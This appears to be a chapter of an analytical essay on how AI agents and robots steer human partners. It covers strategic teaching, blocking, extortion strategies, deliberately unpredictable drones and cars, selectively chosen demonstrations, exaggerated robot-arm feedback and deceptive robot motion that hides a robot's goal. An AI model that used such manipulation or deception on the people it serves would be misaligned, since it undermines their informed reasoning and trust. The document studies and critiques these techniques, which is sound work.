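Ghose and colleagues use a similar idea to discover a person's goal, steering a robot towards critical decision points. For each situation, the planner compares what people with different goals would probably do next and adds up the differences. Suppose that at one point someone making onion soup would reach for an onion 90% of the time, while someone making tomato soup would do so 10% of the time. If the robot initially assigns the two soups equal probability, it raises the probability of onion soup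 to 90% when the person reaches for an onion.

The researchers tested this in a cooking task with up to 30 meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, and report that the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. This kind of steering relies on the person's choice reflecting their own goal. If the person took whatever was nearest, the robot would learn where the onions were and might mistake that for a preference. The model also assumes that people keep the same goal during an interaction, so it cannot represent a robot changing that goal while trying to discover it.

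The robot uses what it learns to help the person in the kitchen, and to catch them sooner in hide-and-seek. The person's reasoning works equally well in both cases, but in hide-and-seek it helps the robot beat them.

### Teaching a partner who learns

In many games, neither player sees the other's move in advance. If the A and B game works this way, the person has to guess what the agent will do, and could reasonably base that guess on its past choices. Suppose they estimate the probability of B from how often the agent has chosen it, but begin as if they had already seen four choices of A. If q is their estimate, choosing A gives them 3(1 − q) points on average and choosing B gives them 2q, so B becomes their best response once q passes 0.6.

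An agent that matched the person would choose A, and both would keep choosing A. If the agent instead chooses B in every round, whatever the person does, q is n/(n + 4) after n rounds. After six rounds q is 0.6, so the two options are equally good, and we can assume the person stays with A. After seven rounds q is 7/11, or about 0.64, so the person switches to B in round eight.

The agent is using strategic teaching, which means giving up payoff now so that a learning partner comes to expect, and adapt to, a certain way of playing. It gives up 2 points in each of the first seven rounds, or 14 in total. From round eight it gets 3 points instead of 2, so it breaks even at the end of round 21 and is ahead after that. At the end of round 21 the person has 28 points, instead of the 63 they would have had if both players had kept choosing A.

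The pair earns 5 points in total each round they match, whichever option they choose, so seven rounds of mismatches lose them 35 points that later rounds can't make up.

Teaching is worthwhile for the agent only if the game lasts long enough. An agent that valued each round's points at less than about 94% of the previous round's wouldn't teach, even in an endless game. Whether teaching is worthwhile also depends on what the person expects at the start. If they began as if they had seen A ten times, the agent would need 16 rounds of B to convert them, giving up 32 points.

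The person responded sensibly throughout, choosing what their evidence favoured, and they were right to expect B in round eight. They would also have passed the reasons test. If matching on B had given them only 1 point, they would have needed to expect the agent to choose B more than 75% of the time before choosing it themselves, and the agent would have had to persist for 13 rounds.

They missed that the agent kept choosing B because of how they learn. They treated its choices as something that happens with a certain frequency whatever they do. Someone who realised why the agent chose B could ask whether it would give in if they kept choosing A. If it would give in after ten rounds, the person would lose 6 points by holding out from round eight to round ten, and would recover them within six rounds of A.

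The result of the disclosure test therefore depends on whether the agent is bluffing. If it is, a person who finds out will hold out and the influence will fail. If the agent will never give in, a person who knows this should switch in the first round, which would save them the 14 points they would otherwise lose while learning it. The agent would gain even more if the person believed it was stubborn, so it has a motive to claim to be stubborn whether or not it is.

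### People who teach each other

People seem to do some of this teaching themselves. Many models of learning in games assume that players respond only to their own experience and ignore what the other players stand to gain. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated experience-weighted attraction learning and strategic teaching in repeated games*, added sophisticated players to such a model. The ordinary learners score each move and adjust the scores as they see how the moves turn out. The sophisticated players take into account that others are learning, and can teach them. Camerer and colleagues found that the mixed model described and predicted behaviour better than the one with only ordinary learners.

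*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tests the idea in games where one player stays for all eight periods and meets partners who stay only briefly. In a trust game, a long-term borrower might repay early loans so that lenders learn to lend, then keep the money near the end. In an entry game, an established firm might fight the first newcomers at a loss to discourage later ones.

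Some long-term players may repay simply because they are honest, or fight because they are aggressive, so the researchers first measured how common such players were in one-shot games, where there is nobody to teach. Across 28 sessions and 25,000 observations, the teaching model fitted modestly better than a rival model in which players make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This is some evidence that people teach, but it doesn't show what any particular borrower was thinking.

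Chong, Camerer and Ho, in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, also allow for shortsighted long-term players, who could teach but don't. The same person might be a teacher in one game and a learner in another, so being a learner doesn't mean that someone can't reason strategically. They may have had no reason to suspect that someone was teaching them.

Robots can exploit a partner's rule for reacting even when that rule has little to do with payoffs. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that passes blocks to a person building a tower. If the person uses the closest block as the base, the robot can choose the base by pushing the block it wants towards them. If they build from the top down, the same push decides what goes on top. The robot has to discover which rule the person follows, and in the user study it got people to build its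 target tower in fewer than 35 interactions.

Someone who has no preference among the blocks isn't making a mistake by using the closest one. But unlike the learner in the A and B game, they haven't found that they gain more from the robot's preferred tower. If they did care which tower they built, the result of the reasons test would depend on whether they stopped using the closest block when doing so produced a bad tower.

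### Blocking the onions

Hong and colleagues trained agents that played Overcooked with people under changed scoring rules. In one version, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it; in another, if it contained only tomatoes. People who played as usual, as if every soup were worth the same, would do badly in both.

Ten people played with the agents, and the researchers recorded 30 games for each method and kitchen layout. The agents trained by offline reinforcement learning scored higher than both agents trained to imitate recorded players and agents trained in a simulator with a population of other artificial players.

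A second experiment, with the same ten people, used layouts in which players could get in each other's way. Tomato soups again counted double. The agent estimated the partner's current strategy from recent moves, so it blocked the onions only while the partner seemed to be heading for them.

To check that the partner's behaviour mattered, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted player that always fetched onions. All the methods performed about equally well with this player, so the better agents weren't simply better at their own share of the work. With human partners, the team scored much more in the last hundred steps of a game than in the first hundred.

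Hong and colleagues say that such strategies wouldn't be needed with "optimally rational humans who understand precisely what they should do". That condition includes understanding as well as rationality, so an agent that succeeds with these strategies isn't necessarily exploiting poor reasoning. For example, someone who hasn't heard about the tomato bonus can reason perfectly and still fetch onions.

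Blocking would also work on a perfect reasoner who thinks all soups are worth the same. Suppose an onion takes them six seconds to fetch and a tomato takes eight, but the onion takes eleven when the agent stands in the way. They will fetch onions before the agent arrives and tomatoes afterwards. The agent wouldn't need to block them if they had the relevant information.

The blocked person now does what is best for the team's score, but only because the onions are hard to reach. They still don't know that tomato soups count double, so when the agent walks away, they have good reason to return to the onions. If they carry on with tomatoes, they may have sensibly inferred that the agent would block them again, or they may have formed a habit.

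To test whether players take a nearby plate because it saves time, an experimenter could keep the plate just as close but make it slower to pick up. Players who were responding to the time saved would mostly stop taking it. The same test could be used for many other nudges that work by placement.

### Incentives and pressure

All these people weigh their options and choose the better one, as defenders of incentives can point out. Someone who gives in to a threat does the same, which is why proponents of the pressure accounts object to what the person would lose by refusing, not to the person's reasoning.

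One way to separate acceptable incentives from pressure is to ask whether the agent adds to what the partner could otherwise have had or takes something away. An agent that works faster whenever its partner plates food adds something, while one that blocks access to the onions takes something away, even if the partner ends up with a higher score.

In the A and B game, the agent takes away the 3 points that the person would have earned from A. It could instead offer the person points to agree to B. To leave them no worse off, it would have to give them 1 of its 3 points. It would then have 2, the same as it gets from A, so it would gain nothing. The agent's entire gain from teaching therefore comes at the person's expense.

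The kitchen can be different because plating may increase the number of soups the team serves. If the team serves six instead of four, an agent could share the extra gain to compensate a partner who preferred fetching onions.

To apply this test, we have to decide what the partner was entitled to, which isn't always obvious on the road. A merging car takes space that another driver might have used, but drivers don't own the space in front of them. In one study by Sagheb and colleagues, people rarely yielded to an autonomous car at a roundabout, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. If so, they were responding to a rule about who should go first as well as to their likely score.

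Extortion strategies show how strong pressure can be when nothing is hidden. Take a different game, in which each player can help or hold back. If both help, they get 3 points each, and if both hold back, they get 1 each. If only one helps, the helper gets nothing and the other gets 5. The agent never helps after a round in which both held back. Otherwise it helps with a probability that depends on the previous round:

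- 11/13 if both players helped;
- 1/2 if only the agent helped;
- 7/26 if only the person helped.

With these fractions, the agent's average gain above 1 point over a long game is three times the person's, however the person plays. If the person always helps, they get about 1.91 points a round and the agent gets about 3.73, whereas both end up with 1 point a round if the person never helps. The person therefore scores highest by helping every time, although most of the benefit goes to the agent.

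If a partner helps because helping earns more points, the influence passes the reasons test. It also passes the disclosure test, because the agent could tell the partner its probabilities and they would still work. The control test is less clear, because a partner who refuses loses almost half their points.

Refusing can still be reasonable. The person loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, and the agent loses 2.73. If the agent can learn, the person can use refusal to teach it to share more fairly. If it can't, the person may still prefer a lower score to an unfair split. A planner that models people as maximising only their own points would treat refusal as an error, but the person may care about something the score leaves out.

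### When influence fades

The leader-follower planner assumes that people respond the same way every time. Sagheb and colleagues tested this assumption with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person encountered an autonomous car 36 times: 12 on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The car treated each encounter as a new game and tried to slow the person down. Online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Simulator participants drove, after practising without the autonomous car until they consistently reached expert scores.

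By the last encounter, online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first (p < .001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where few had yielded at first. People in the simulator travelled significantly further by the end in all three settings. Because they had practised beforehand, better driving skills probably don't explain the whole change.

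A second study gives weaker evidence of fading. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path. One version of the drone planned as a leader but backed away whenever the person came within a fixed distance. On average, it spent longer reversing in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, which suggests people had learned to insist on going first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .09).

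The planner modeled the person as a follower who would adjust to the drone's path. If people did learn that the drone always backs away, they reversed the roles, because they could keep walking and let the drone adjust.

This kind of fading is consistent with good reasoning. Suppose a driver gains 10 points by passing the car and loses 100 in a collision. Passing is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below about 9%. A driver who has never met the car might put the chance at 20% and yield. After a dozen encounters in which the car gave way, they might put it at 2% and pass. They weigh the options the same way both times, but they have learned more about the car.

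Learning from the score alone could produce the same change. To distinguish this from reasoning, researchers could tell experienced drivers that today's car never gives way. Drivers who are reasoning about the car should yield at the next encounter, while those who have only learned which move scores well would need a collision or two first.

Influence can also last without bypassing reasoning. The person in the A and B game keeps choosing B because the agent really does keep choosing it. A car that never gave way could make sensible drivers yield forever. Influence fades when people discover that a move affects their prospects less than it first seemed to.

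Sagheb and colleagues sustained the influence by making that discovery harder. Their second version of the drone received extra reward for actions that would leave the person more uncertain about its goal. In practice, it switched at random between backing away early and backing away only when the person was very close. It spent significantly less time reversing than the predictable drone.

In a third study, 20 people each drove 180 trials with three versions of an autonomous car. The first used a leader-follower planner, and the second added random noise to that planner's movements. The third modelled how people's strategies change over repeated encounters and planned for those changes. All three slowed people or got them to yield at first, but only the third kept doing so. Participants rated it harder to predict than the other two and said they changed their own driving more because of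 it.

A person who waits for an unpredictable drone may be reasoning well, since waiting is a sensible precaution if they can't tell when it will stop. But the drone influences them by keeping them from learning something that would change their decision. Telling them that it switches at random between two stopping distances might not weaken the influence, because they would still have a reason to wait. If they were told which distance it was using this time as they stepped forward, they could decide whether they needed to wait.

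## Demonstrations and chosen experience

The unpredictable drone kept people waiting by making it hard for them to learn where it would stop. An agent can also steer people by choosing what they learn. Suppose the soup kitchen has a narrow passage behind the stove, and the agent wants the person to carry soup through it instead of going the long way round. The agent can choose when to walk through the passage while the person is watching, without having to block the long way or reward the short one.

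When an agent chooses the trips a person learns from, it gives them selected evidence, meaning true observations that someone else picked. The person may think hard about these real trips, but what they should conclude depends on how the agent chose the trips, which the person may not know.

### Ten trips through the passage

Bayes' rule describes how a rational learner changes their beliefs when they see something new:

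P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ (the total of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is what the learner has seen. P(h) is the prior, or how probable the learner thought h was before seeing d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, or how probable d would be if h were true.

Suppose the person thinks the passage is clear either 50% or 80% of the time, and considers the two equally probable. They then see the agent get through on eight trips out of ten. The probability of that result is about 4% if the passage is clear 50% of the time, and about 30% if it is clear 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the 80% hypothesis rises from 50% to 87%.

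Someone who knows nothing about the passage might instead start with a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable. Their first estimate is 0.5, the mean of that prior. After s successes in n trips, the estimate becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in ten trips give 9/12, or 0.75.

The passage is clear only half the time. The rest of the time a waiter is coming through, and anyone carrying soup has to back out. The agent can see the waiter, but the person can't. The agent waited for a clear passage eight times and twice walked in knowing it would have to turn back.

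Now suppose the person thinks the agent would have arranged eight successes whatever the real rate was. The likelihood of seeing eight successes is then 1 for every rate, so seeing them doesn't change the prior probabilities, and the estimate stays at 0.5.

Both learners reason correctly from what they believe about the agent. If the passage is worth using only when it works more than 60% of the time, only the trusting learner will use it.

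A little suspicion can change the person's estimate a lot. Suppose the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent arranged exactly eight successes, and a 90% chance that it just walked through ten times. With a uniform prior, ten ordinary trips produce exactly eight successes only one time in eleven. Seeing eight therefore raises the suspicion from 10% to 55%, and the estimate is about 0.61 instead of 0.75. But if the person thinks a scheming agent was equally likely to arrange any number from six to ten, the suspicion rises only to about 20% and the estimate is 0.70.

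The suspicious learner's estimate of 0.5 is correct only by luck. They learned nothing from the agent, so they would have stayed at 0.5 even if the passage had been clear 90% of the time. To find out more, they have to try the passage themselves. If they make ten trips and five succeed, their estimate is still 0.5, but now they have some evidence for it. A trusting learner who makes the same ten trips adds them to the agent's ten and gets 0.64. If the trusting learner makes a hundred trips instead and half succeed, their estimate is still 0.53.

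### Reasoning well from a chosen sample

Suppose the passage is clear only 20% of the time. The agent has to wait longer for its eight clear moments, but the person still sees eight successes and still uses the passage. The person fails the reasons test because their choice doesn't respond to the most important fact, which is how often the passage is clear.

The player who grabs the nearest plate fails the same test, but that player could see that the pot was empty and took the plate anyway. The person watching the passage would stop using it if they could see the waiter. Their reasoning is sound, but the agent has made what they see of the passage an unreliable guide to it.

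So a demonstration can work entirely through someone's reasoning and still leave them unable to respond to the reasons they have. On the strict reading, such a demonstration doesn't bypass their reasoning, but on Renzo's account it could well be manipulation, because the agent has deliberately interfered with the person's attempt to work out what to do.

The influence also fails the disclosure test, because the ten trips stop counting as evidence about the passage if the person learns that the agent went only when it suited the agent. The influence does pass the control test, since the person can take the long way round whenever they like.

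### Learning from a helpful teacher

If an agent is trying to help, its choice of evidence can make that evidence more informative, though the suspicious learner thinks the choice makes it worthless. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) sets out the mathematics of this and contrasts teaching with two simpler ways in which examples can reach a learner. In weak sampling, someone picks an object at random and says whether it belongs to the concept. In strong sampling, they pick at random from the objects that do belong. A teacher chooses the examples that will best help the learner find the right answer, and a learner who knows this can take it into account.

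Learning from an example on the assumption that a helpful teacher chose it is called pedagogical inference. It uses Bayes' rule with a different likelihood, the chance that a helpful teacher would pick this example:

- P_learner(h | d) is proportional to P_teacher(d | h) × P(h).
- P_teacher(d | h) is proportional to P_learner(h | d)^α.

The number α measures how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and when it is very large, the teacher always picks the most helpful one. The learner's and teacher's formulas depend on each other, because the learner considers what the teacher would show and the teacher considers what the learner would conclude. One way to solve them is to start with a simple guess about how the teacher chooses, then apply the two formulas in turn until the results stop changing.

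For example, a soup machine has one button that stirs the soup and another that either heats it or does nothing. The person thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. The agent presses only the stirring button. If the agent brushed against it by accident, the person learns nothing about the other button and still thinks there is a 50% chance that it heats the soup.

Suppose instead that the agent is teaching. If the second button does nothing, the agent shows only the first. If both work, we first assume it is equally likely to show one or both. Seeing only the first button then raises the learner's probability that the second does nothing to 2/3. But a helpful teacher would realise that showing only one of two working buttons is misleading, and would do it less often. With α set to 1, the chance of showing only the first button when both work falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the learner's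 probability rises to 4/5. Another round of this reasoning takes it to 6/7, and the next to 8/9. Further rounds bring the learner closer to certainty without anyone having touched the second button.

The person has learned about two buttons from one press if the agent was trying to help. But if the agent was hiding the heater, the person is now nearly certain of something false, even though everything the agent demonstrated was true.

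Shafto and colleagues tested their account on 73 undergraduates with a game about hidden rectangles. A teacher who sees the rectangle marks points inside or outside it, and a learner who sees only the points guesses where the rectangle is. The model predicts that teachers will mark opposite corners, and that learners will draw the smallest rectangle that fits. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points that teachers put inside the rectangle were in its corners. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points also tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, while students who picked the points themselves did not.

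The experimenters generated the example points from a set of patterns but told the students that a teacher had picked them. The students' belief about where the examples came from was enough to change what they inferred.

People may not work through the formulas in their heads. Shafto and colleagues point out that a mental process with no explicit back-and-forth could reach the same answers. A cook who has had many good teachers might assume out of habit that an instructor has shown them everything important. That habit would usually serve them well, but an agent that left things out could exploit it.

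### The toy with four functions

Young children make this kind of inference too, sometimes to their disadvantage. For *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues built a toy out of coloured pipes and gave it to 85 children aged four and five in a science museum. The toy squeaked when a child pulled out one tube, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played music and a mirror that reversed the child's face.

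An experimenter told one group that she would show them how her toy worked, made it squeak twice, and then left them to play. With a second group she did the same but stopped right afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her discover the squeak, apparently by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration.

| What the children saw | Kinds of action they tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
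|---|---|---|
| A full lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who had the full lesson also spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident.

Bonawitz and colleagues give the same explanation for this as for the soup machine. A teacher who knew about the light and the music would have shown them, so if she didn't, they probably aren't there. But an interrupted teacher might have been about to show more.

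The interrupted lesson is the best evidence that the children were doing more than copying. Children in that lesson saw the same squeak and heard the same introduction as the first group. If the demonstration had only fixed their attention on the tube, we wouldn't expect them to look for other functions just because the lesson was interrupted with an excuse about writing something down.

In a second experiment, with 64 children, some overheard the lesson instead of receiving it. Those who heard the experimenter teach another child found 0.75 other functions on average, close to the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who heard her teach their parent found 1.31. This makes sense if children assume that a lesson for another child is suitable for them, while a lesson for an adult might leave out different things. The children may also have paid less attention when the pupil was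 their parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule that out, but note that these children were just as likely to learn about the squeaker.

The experimenter also told the children "This is how my toy works!", which suggests that there is nothing more to know. We therefore can't tell from the study how much a silent demonstration would have narrowed their play. The study does show that a true demonstration can mislead, and Bonawitz and colleagues describe the experimenter as acting "deceptively" when she showed only one function.

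An agent could discourage its partner from exploring without meaning to. Suppose it shows someone a decent way to divide the cooking. If they think it knows the kitchen well and is teaching them, they may stop looking for a better way, including one the agent has never found. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners explore before anyone teaches them.

### Showing and doing

A person can make these inferences only if they have some idea whether the agent is teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner washes their hands after touching the raw meat, but someone teaching a beginner washes them slowly and in plain view, to make clear that raw chicken shouldn't touch other food.

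Their model begins with an observer who assumes that the other person is just getting on with the task. The demonstrator predicts what this observer would conclude from each possible course of action, and favours the ones that lead to the right conclusion:

P_showing(j | R) is proportional to P_observing(R | j)^α

Here j is a sequence of actions, R is the reward or goal the demonstrator wants to convey, and α again measures how strongly the demonstrator prefers the most informative choice.

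Suppose the onions are on the left of the counter and the tomatoes are on the right. A cook who wants onions can swing left or go up the middle. Both are equally quick, so they choose each half the time. A cook who wants tomatoes goes up the middle 90% of the time and swings left the other 10%. An observer who starts out undecided and sees the cook swing left should think there is an 83% chance that they want onions. If the cook goes up the middle, the chance is 36%. With α set to 1, a cook who is trying to show that they want onions will swing left 70% of the time instead of 50%.

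In an online experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner would do after watching them. The second group took the more revealing route to the goal an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the first group. Either route would have identified the goal once the person stepped onto it.

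A second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and blue tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away two points when stepped on, and an observer couldn't tell which. People just doing the task went straight to the end, while people demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours and sometimes doubled back. The demonstrators revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group.

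These detours also helped a learner that had no model of teaching. Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which recovered the true values of the tiles better from showing than from doing. So well-chosen evidence can help a learner even when it doesn't understand that someone chose the evidence.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) then tested human observers. Each watched paths from people who had been either doing or showing the tile task. The researchers told only some observers that the demonstrator was deliberately communicating. The observers then judged which colours were safe.

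The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing, but only about 1.14 times as high when the observer was told that the path was deliberate. Showing and telling raised observers' confidence by almost the same amount, 3.34 and 3.57 points on the researchers' measure.

People may therefore become more confident in a demonstration because they think it is meant for them, even when that belief adds little to their accuracy. The experiment didn't test this comparison directly, but it suggests that an agent could increase its influence without providing better evidence by pausing before each trip through the passage and waiting for the person to look up.

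### The arm that exaggerated

In the examples so far, agents choose among things the learner could have seen anyway. The teaching method that Tian and colleagues tried on a robot arm goes further by changing what the learner's own actions appear to do.

The person steers the arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. They have an internal model of the arm, meaning their beliefs about how it responds, and they revise it as they watch the arm move. A neural network trained on recordings of people learning the task predicts these revisions. The robot plans around them, sharing control with the person as in the simulation with three trays. In the simulated version of the task, its reward in simplified notation was

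−(the person's model − the true model)² − (the executed movement − the person's command)²

The first part penalises mistaken beliefs and the second penalises interference. The robot intervenes when the predicted correction to the person's model outweighs the penalty for interfering.

The modelled person again thinks the robot exerts no control, so they attribute everything the arm does, including the part the robot added, to their own command and the arm's physics.

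To see why this could help, suppose the arm drifts 2 centimetres to the left on every move. The person starts by assuming no drift, and after each move they shift their estimate a quarter of the way towards the drift they saw. After two moves, they estimate a drift of about 0.9 centimetres. If the robot adds another 2 centimetres to each of those moves, the person sees a drift of 4 centimetres each time, and their estimate reaches 1.75. The robot then stops interfering. By exaggerating the drift, it has brought the person's estimate closer to the true value than accurate movements would have.

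If the person had known about the extra 2 centimetres, they could have subtracted them, and would then have learned no faster than alone. So this influence also fails the disclosure test, at least for such a simple learner, even though its whole purpose is to give them an accurate belief. A real person told that the robot was exaggerating might do better than this simple learner, because they would know which fault to look for.

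Tian and colleagues trained the model on data from 12 people and tested the robot on 10 others. Participants guided the arm to four points in a diamond pattern. Software biased the arm in one direction, and each person practised with one bias while the robot taught them and a different bias while it did not. They had three attempts of about a minute each in both conditions.

The robot exaggerated the bias at the start. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when it was teaching (p = 0.001). But the participants didn't report significantly better performance (p = 0.689) or a significantly better understanding of the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest the sessions were too short for people to notice the difference.

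With only ten participants, the survey could easily have missed a real difference in understanding. Still, the result fits the possibility that people adjusted their hands without forming a view of the arm that they could put into words. The assumption that the robot exerts no control is part of the model, and we can't tell from the commands whether the participants believed it.

The learner depends heavily on the robot's designers, because if the reward contained a false description of the arm, the same planner would choose actions to teach that description. In the invented example, a robot that never stopped adding its 2 centimetres would leave the person believing that the arm drifts by 4 centimetres. Tian and colleagues also warn that if people have a bias that the model doesn't represent, the robot could influence them in unintended ways.

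### Learning from programs that play to win

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played Go to win, not to teach people. In March 2016 it beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, who later said that its moves had made him wonder whether the ones he knew were right.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied how professional play changed afterwards. They used another strong program, KataGo, to compare more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021 with the best alternatives it could find. The quality of play had changed comparatively little over the previous 66 years, but it rose substantially after 2016.

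Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before 2016, moves that took a game into a sequence not found in the records scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

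- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply. Their play improved between moves 21 and 50 as well.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Those had also improved.

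This suggests that players learned something they could apply to new positions. But the comparison is between play before and after 2016, so other changes in the profession could have contributed. The measure also comes from a program, which may favour a style of play that professionals picked up from similar programs.

Unlike the person watching the passage, these players didn't have to ask why they were being shown a particular move, because AlphaGo didn't choose its moves to influence their beliefs. They could also try its ideas against opponents who were doing their best to refute them, which gave them ample opportunity to find out if the ideas were bad.

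*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method for finding chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game without studying human play. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it seemed absent from human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, and all four did better afterwards than at the start.

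Four players are too few to show how well this would work in general. But they were experts who could examine each position and judge whether the program's idea made sense. A beginner given the same positions would have to take much more on trust.

### Packed luggage

In his lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant imagines packing his luggage to make people think he is going on a journey when he isn't. He doesn't count this as a lie, because he hasn't declared his plans and the onlookers have no right to demand that he do so.

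Kant packs his bags only because he expects onlookers to conclude, wrongly, that he is going on a journey. Like a liar, he wants them to hold a false belief, and he has arranged their evidence to produce it. This counts against the defence that people are responsible for the conclusions they draw, since someone might pack to sort out their clothes and an onlooker who wants to know about a journey can ask.

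The defence is weaker when the person packing has invited others to learn from what he does. If he calls a friend over and packs slowly in front of them, the friend can fairly assume he means to tell them something. In the kitchen, an agent that uses the passage while the person happens to be watching is like Kant packing his luggage, but an agent that waits for the person's attention before each successful trip presents itself as a teacher, and the person trusts it as one.

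The effect on the person's reasoning is much the same with or without the invitation. They draw a sensible conclusion from what they see, and would abandon it if they knew why the agent had acted. But the invitation gives them a stronger complaint, because the agent encouraged the trust it then abused.

Robots can plan this kind of deception with the same mathematics used to plan demonstrations. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, study robots that move in ways that hide their goals from an observer. Like a helpful demonstrator, the robot needs a model of what the observer will infer from its movements, but it uses the model to find movements that lead to the wrong inference.

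In the onion example, changing only the sign of α, from 1 to −1, makes the formula favour paths that make the true goal look less probable. A robot that wants onions then goes up the middle 70% of the time, which leads an unsuspecting observer to expect it to take the tomatoes.

An observer who knows that robots do this can protect themselves, but they also lose information from honest robots. Suppose they think the robot is as likely to be hiding its goal as showing it. With these formulas, a robot that wants onions is then equally likely to take either path, and so is one that wants tomatoes. The observer should therefore ignore the path, even when the robot is honestly trying to show them where it is going.

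## Arranging the environment

A robot that hides its goal has to move while somebody is watching, but an agent can also steer people by arranging a room before they come in. In the soup kitchen, it could line up the plates on the counter overnight and then leave.

Cafeteria managers, employers and governments also steer people by arranging the options they choose from. A manager who puts fruit at eye level expects customers to buy more of it, though crisps are still on sale at the same price. This is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts people's choices without removing any option or changing incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the setting in which a person chooses "choice architecture". It includes the order, placement and wording of the options, and the default,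 which is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing.

Critics say that nudges bypass people's reasoning, and many defenders agree but think the benefits justify it. The philosopher Neil Levy disagrees with both sides because he thinks most nudges work by giving people reasons. If he is right, a plate on the counter could influence someone in much the same way as advice.

### The critics' case

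Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a 2010 essay by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who distinguish freedom, which depends on a person's options, from autonomy, which is a person's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who starts a voluntary pension plan gives staff a new option. If the employer then enrols everyone by default, knowing that people rarely get round to opting out, staff have the same options as before, but what they do now reflects the employer's tactics as well as their own view of pensions.

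Hausman and Welch think influencing people without their noticing can be worse than openly constraining them. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has at least chosen to wear it, while someone who brushes because of the hidden message hasn't chosen to brush.

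They don't object to every nudge. A cooling-off period after a sale protects people from their own haste without pushing them towards either choice. They also admit that an argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile. But they see a large difference in aim between someone who offers facts and valid arguments and someone who takes advantage of another person's inattention, because the second is trying to replace that person's judgement with their own. That difference is in the influencer, though, and two listeners could go through the same mental process even if the speakers' aims differed.

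Jeremy Waldron, in The New York Review of Books (2014), describes nudging as an equation in which a rule of thumb and a choice architecture together produce an outcome. If a diner always takes the first item on the menu, a nudger who can't change that rule can move the salad to the top. The diner eats better but still chooses by position. Waldron would rather have someone make him better at choosing.

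He gives a similar example involving information. Lawmakers warn that alcohol is responsible for 31% of road deaths in the United States. The figure is frightening, but it is a poor guide to the danger of one drunk journey. With about 112 million self-reported drunk drives a year and 10,228 deaths in 2010, there was roughly one death for every 11,000 drives. People who give up drunk driving because of the 31% figure have made the right decision without considering the relevant number.

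The problem with these nudges, according to Hausman (2022) in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, is that they correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the same mental mechanisms that create those flaws. Waldron's diner is a clear case. They would have taken cake if it had been placed first, so they fail the reasons test.

### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

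Levy's reply in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) starts by defining a reasoning mechanism as one whose function is to respond appropriately to reasons, meaning considerations for or against an action or belief. Under this definition, the mechanism need not be slow or conscious. An experienced handball player who picks a good pass at once may be responding to more reasons than a beginner who stops to think.

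*Nudges and Reasoning*, a post for the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, argues that placement and defaults usually carry information. An option is usually the default because most people find it good enough or because experts chose it. Going along with defaults is often sensible, and it saves people the effort of checking others' judgement.

Levy argues that people have this tendency because evolution gave us dispositions that helped us respond to information, and that experience can train others. Someone who follows a recommendation from a reliable friend is reasoning well, even if they would have chosen differently without it. Levy thinks the same is true of someone who follows a recommendation that a default implies. So a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons like it.

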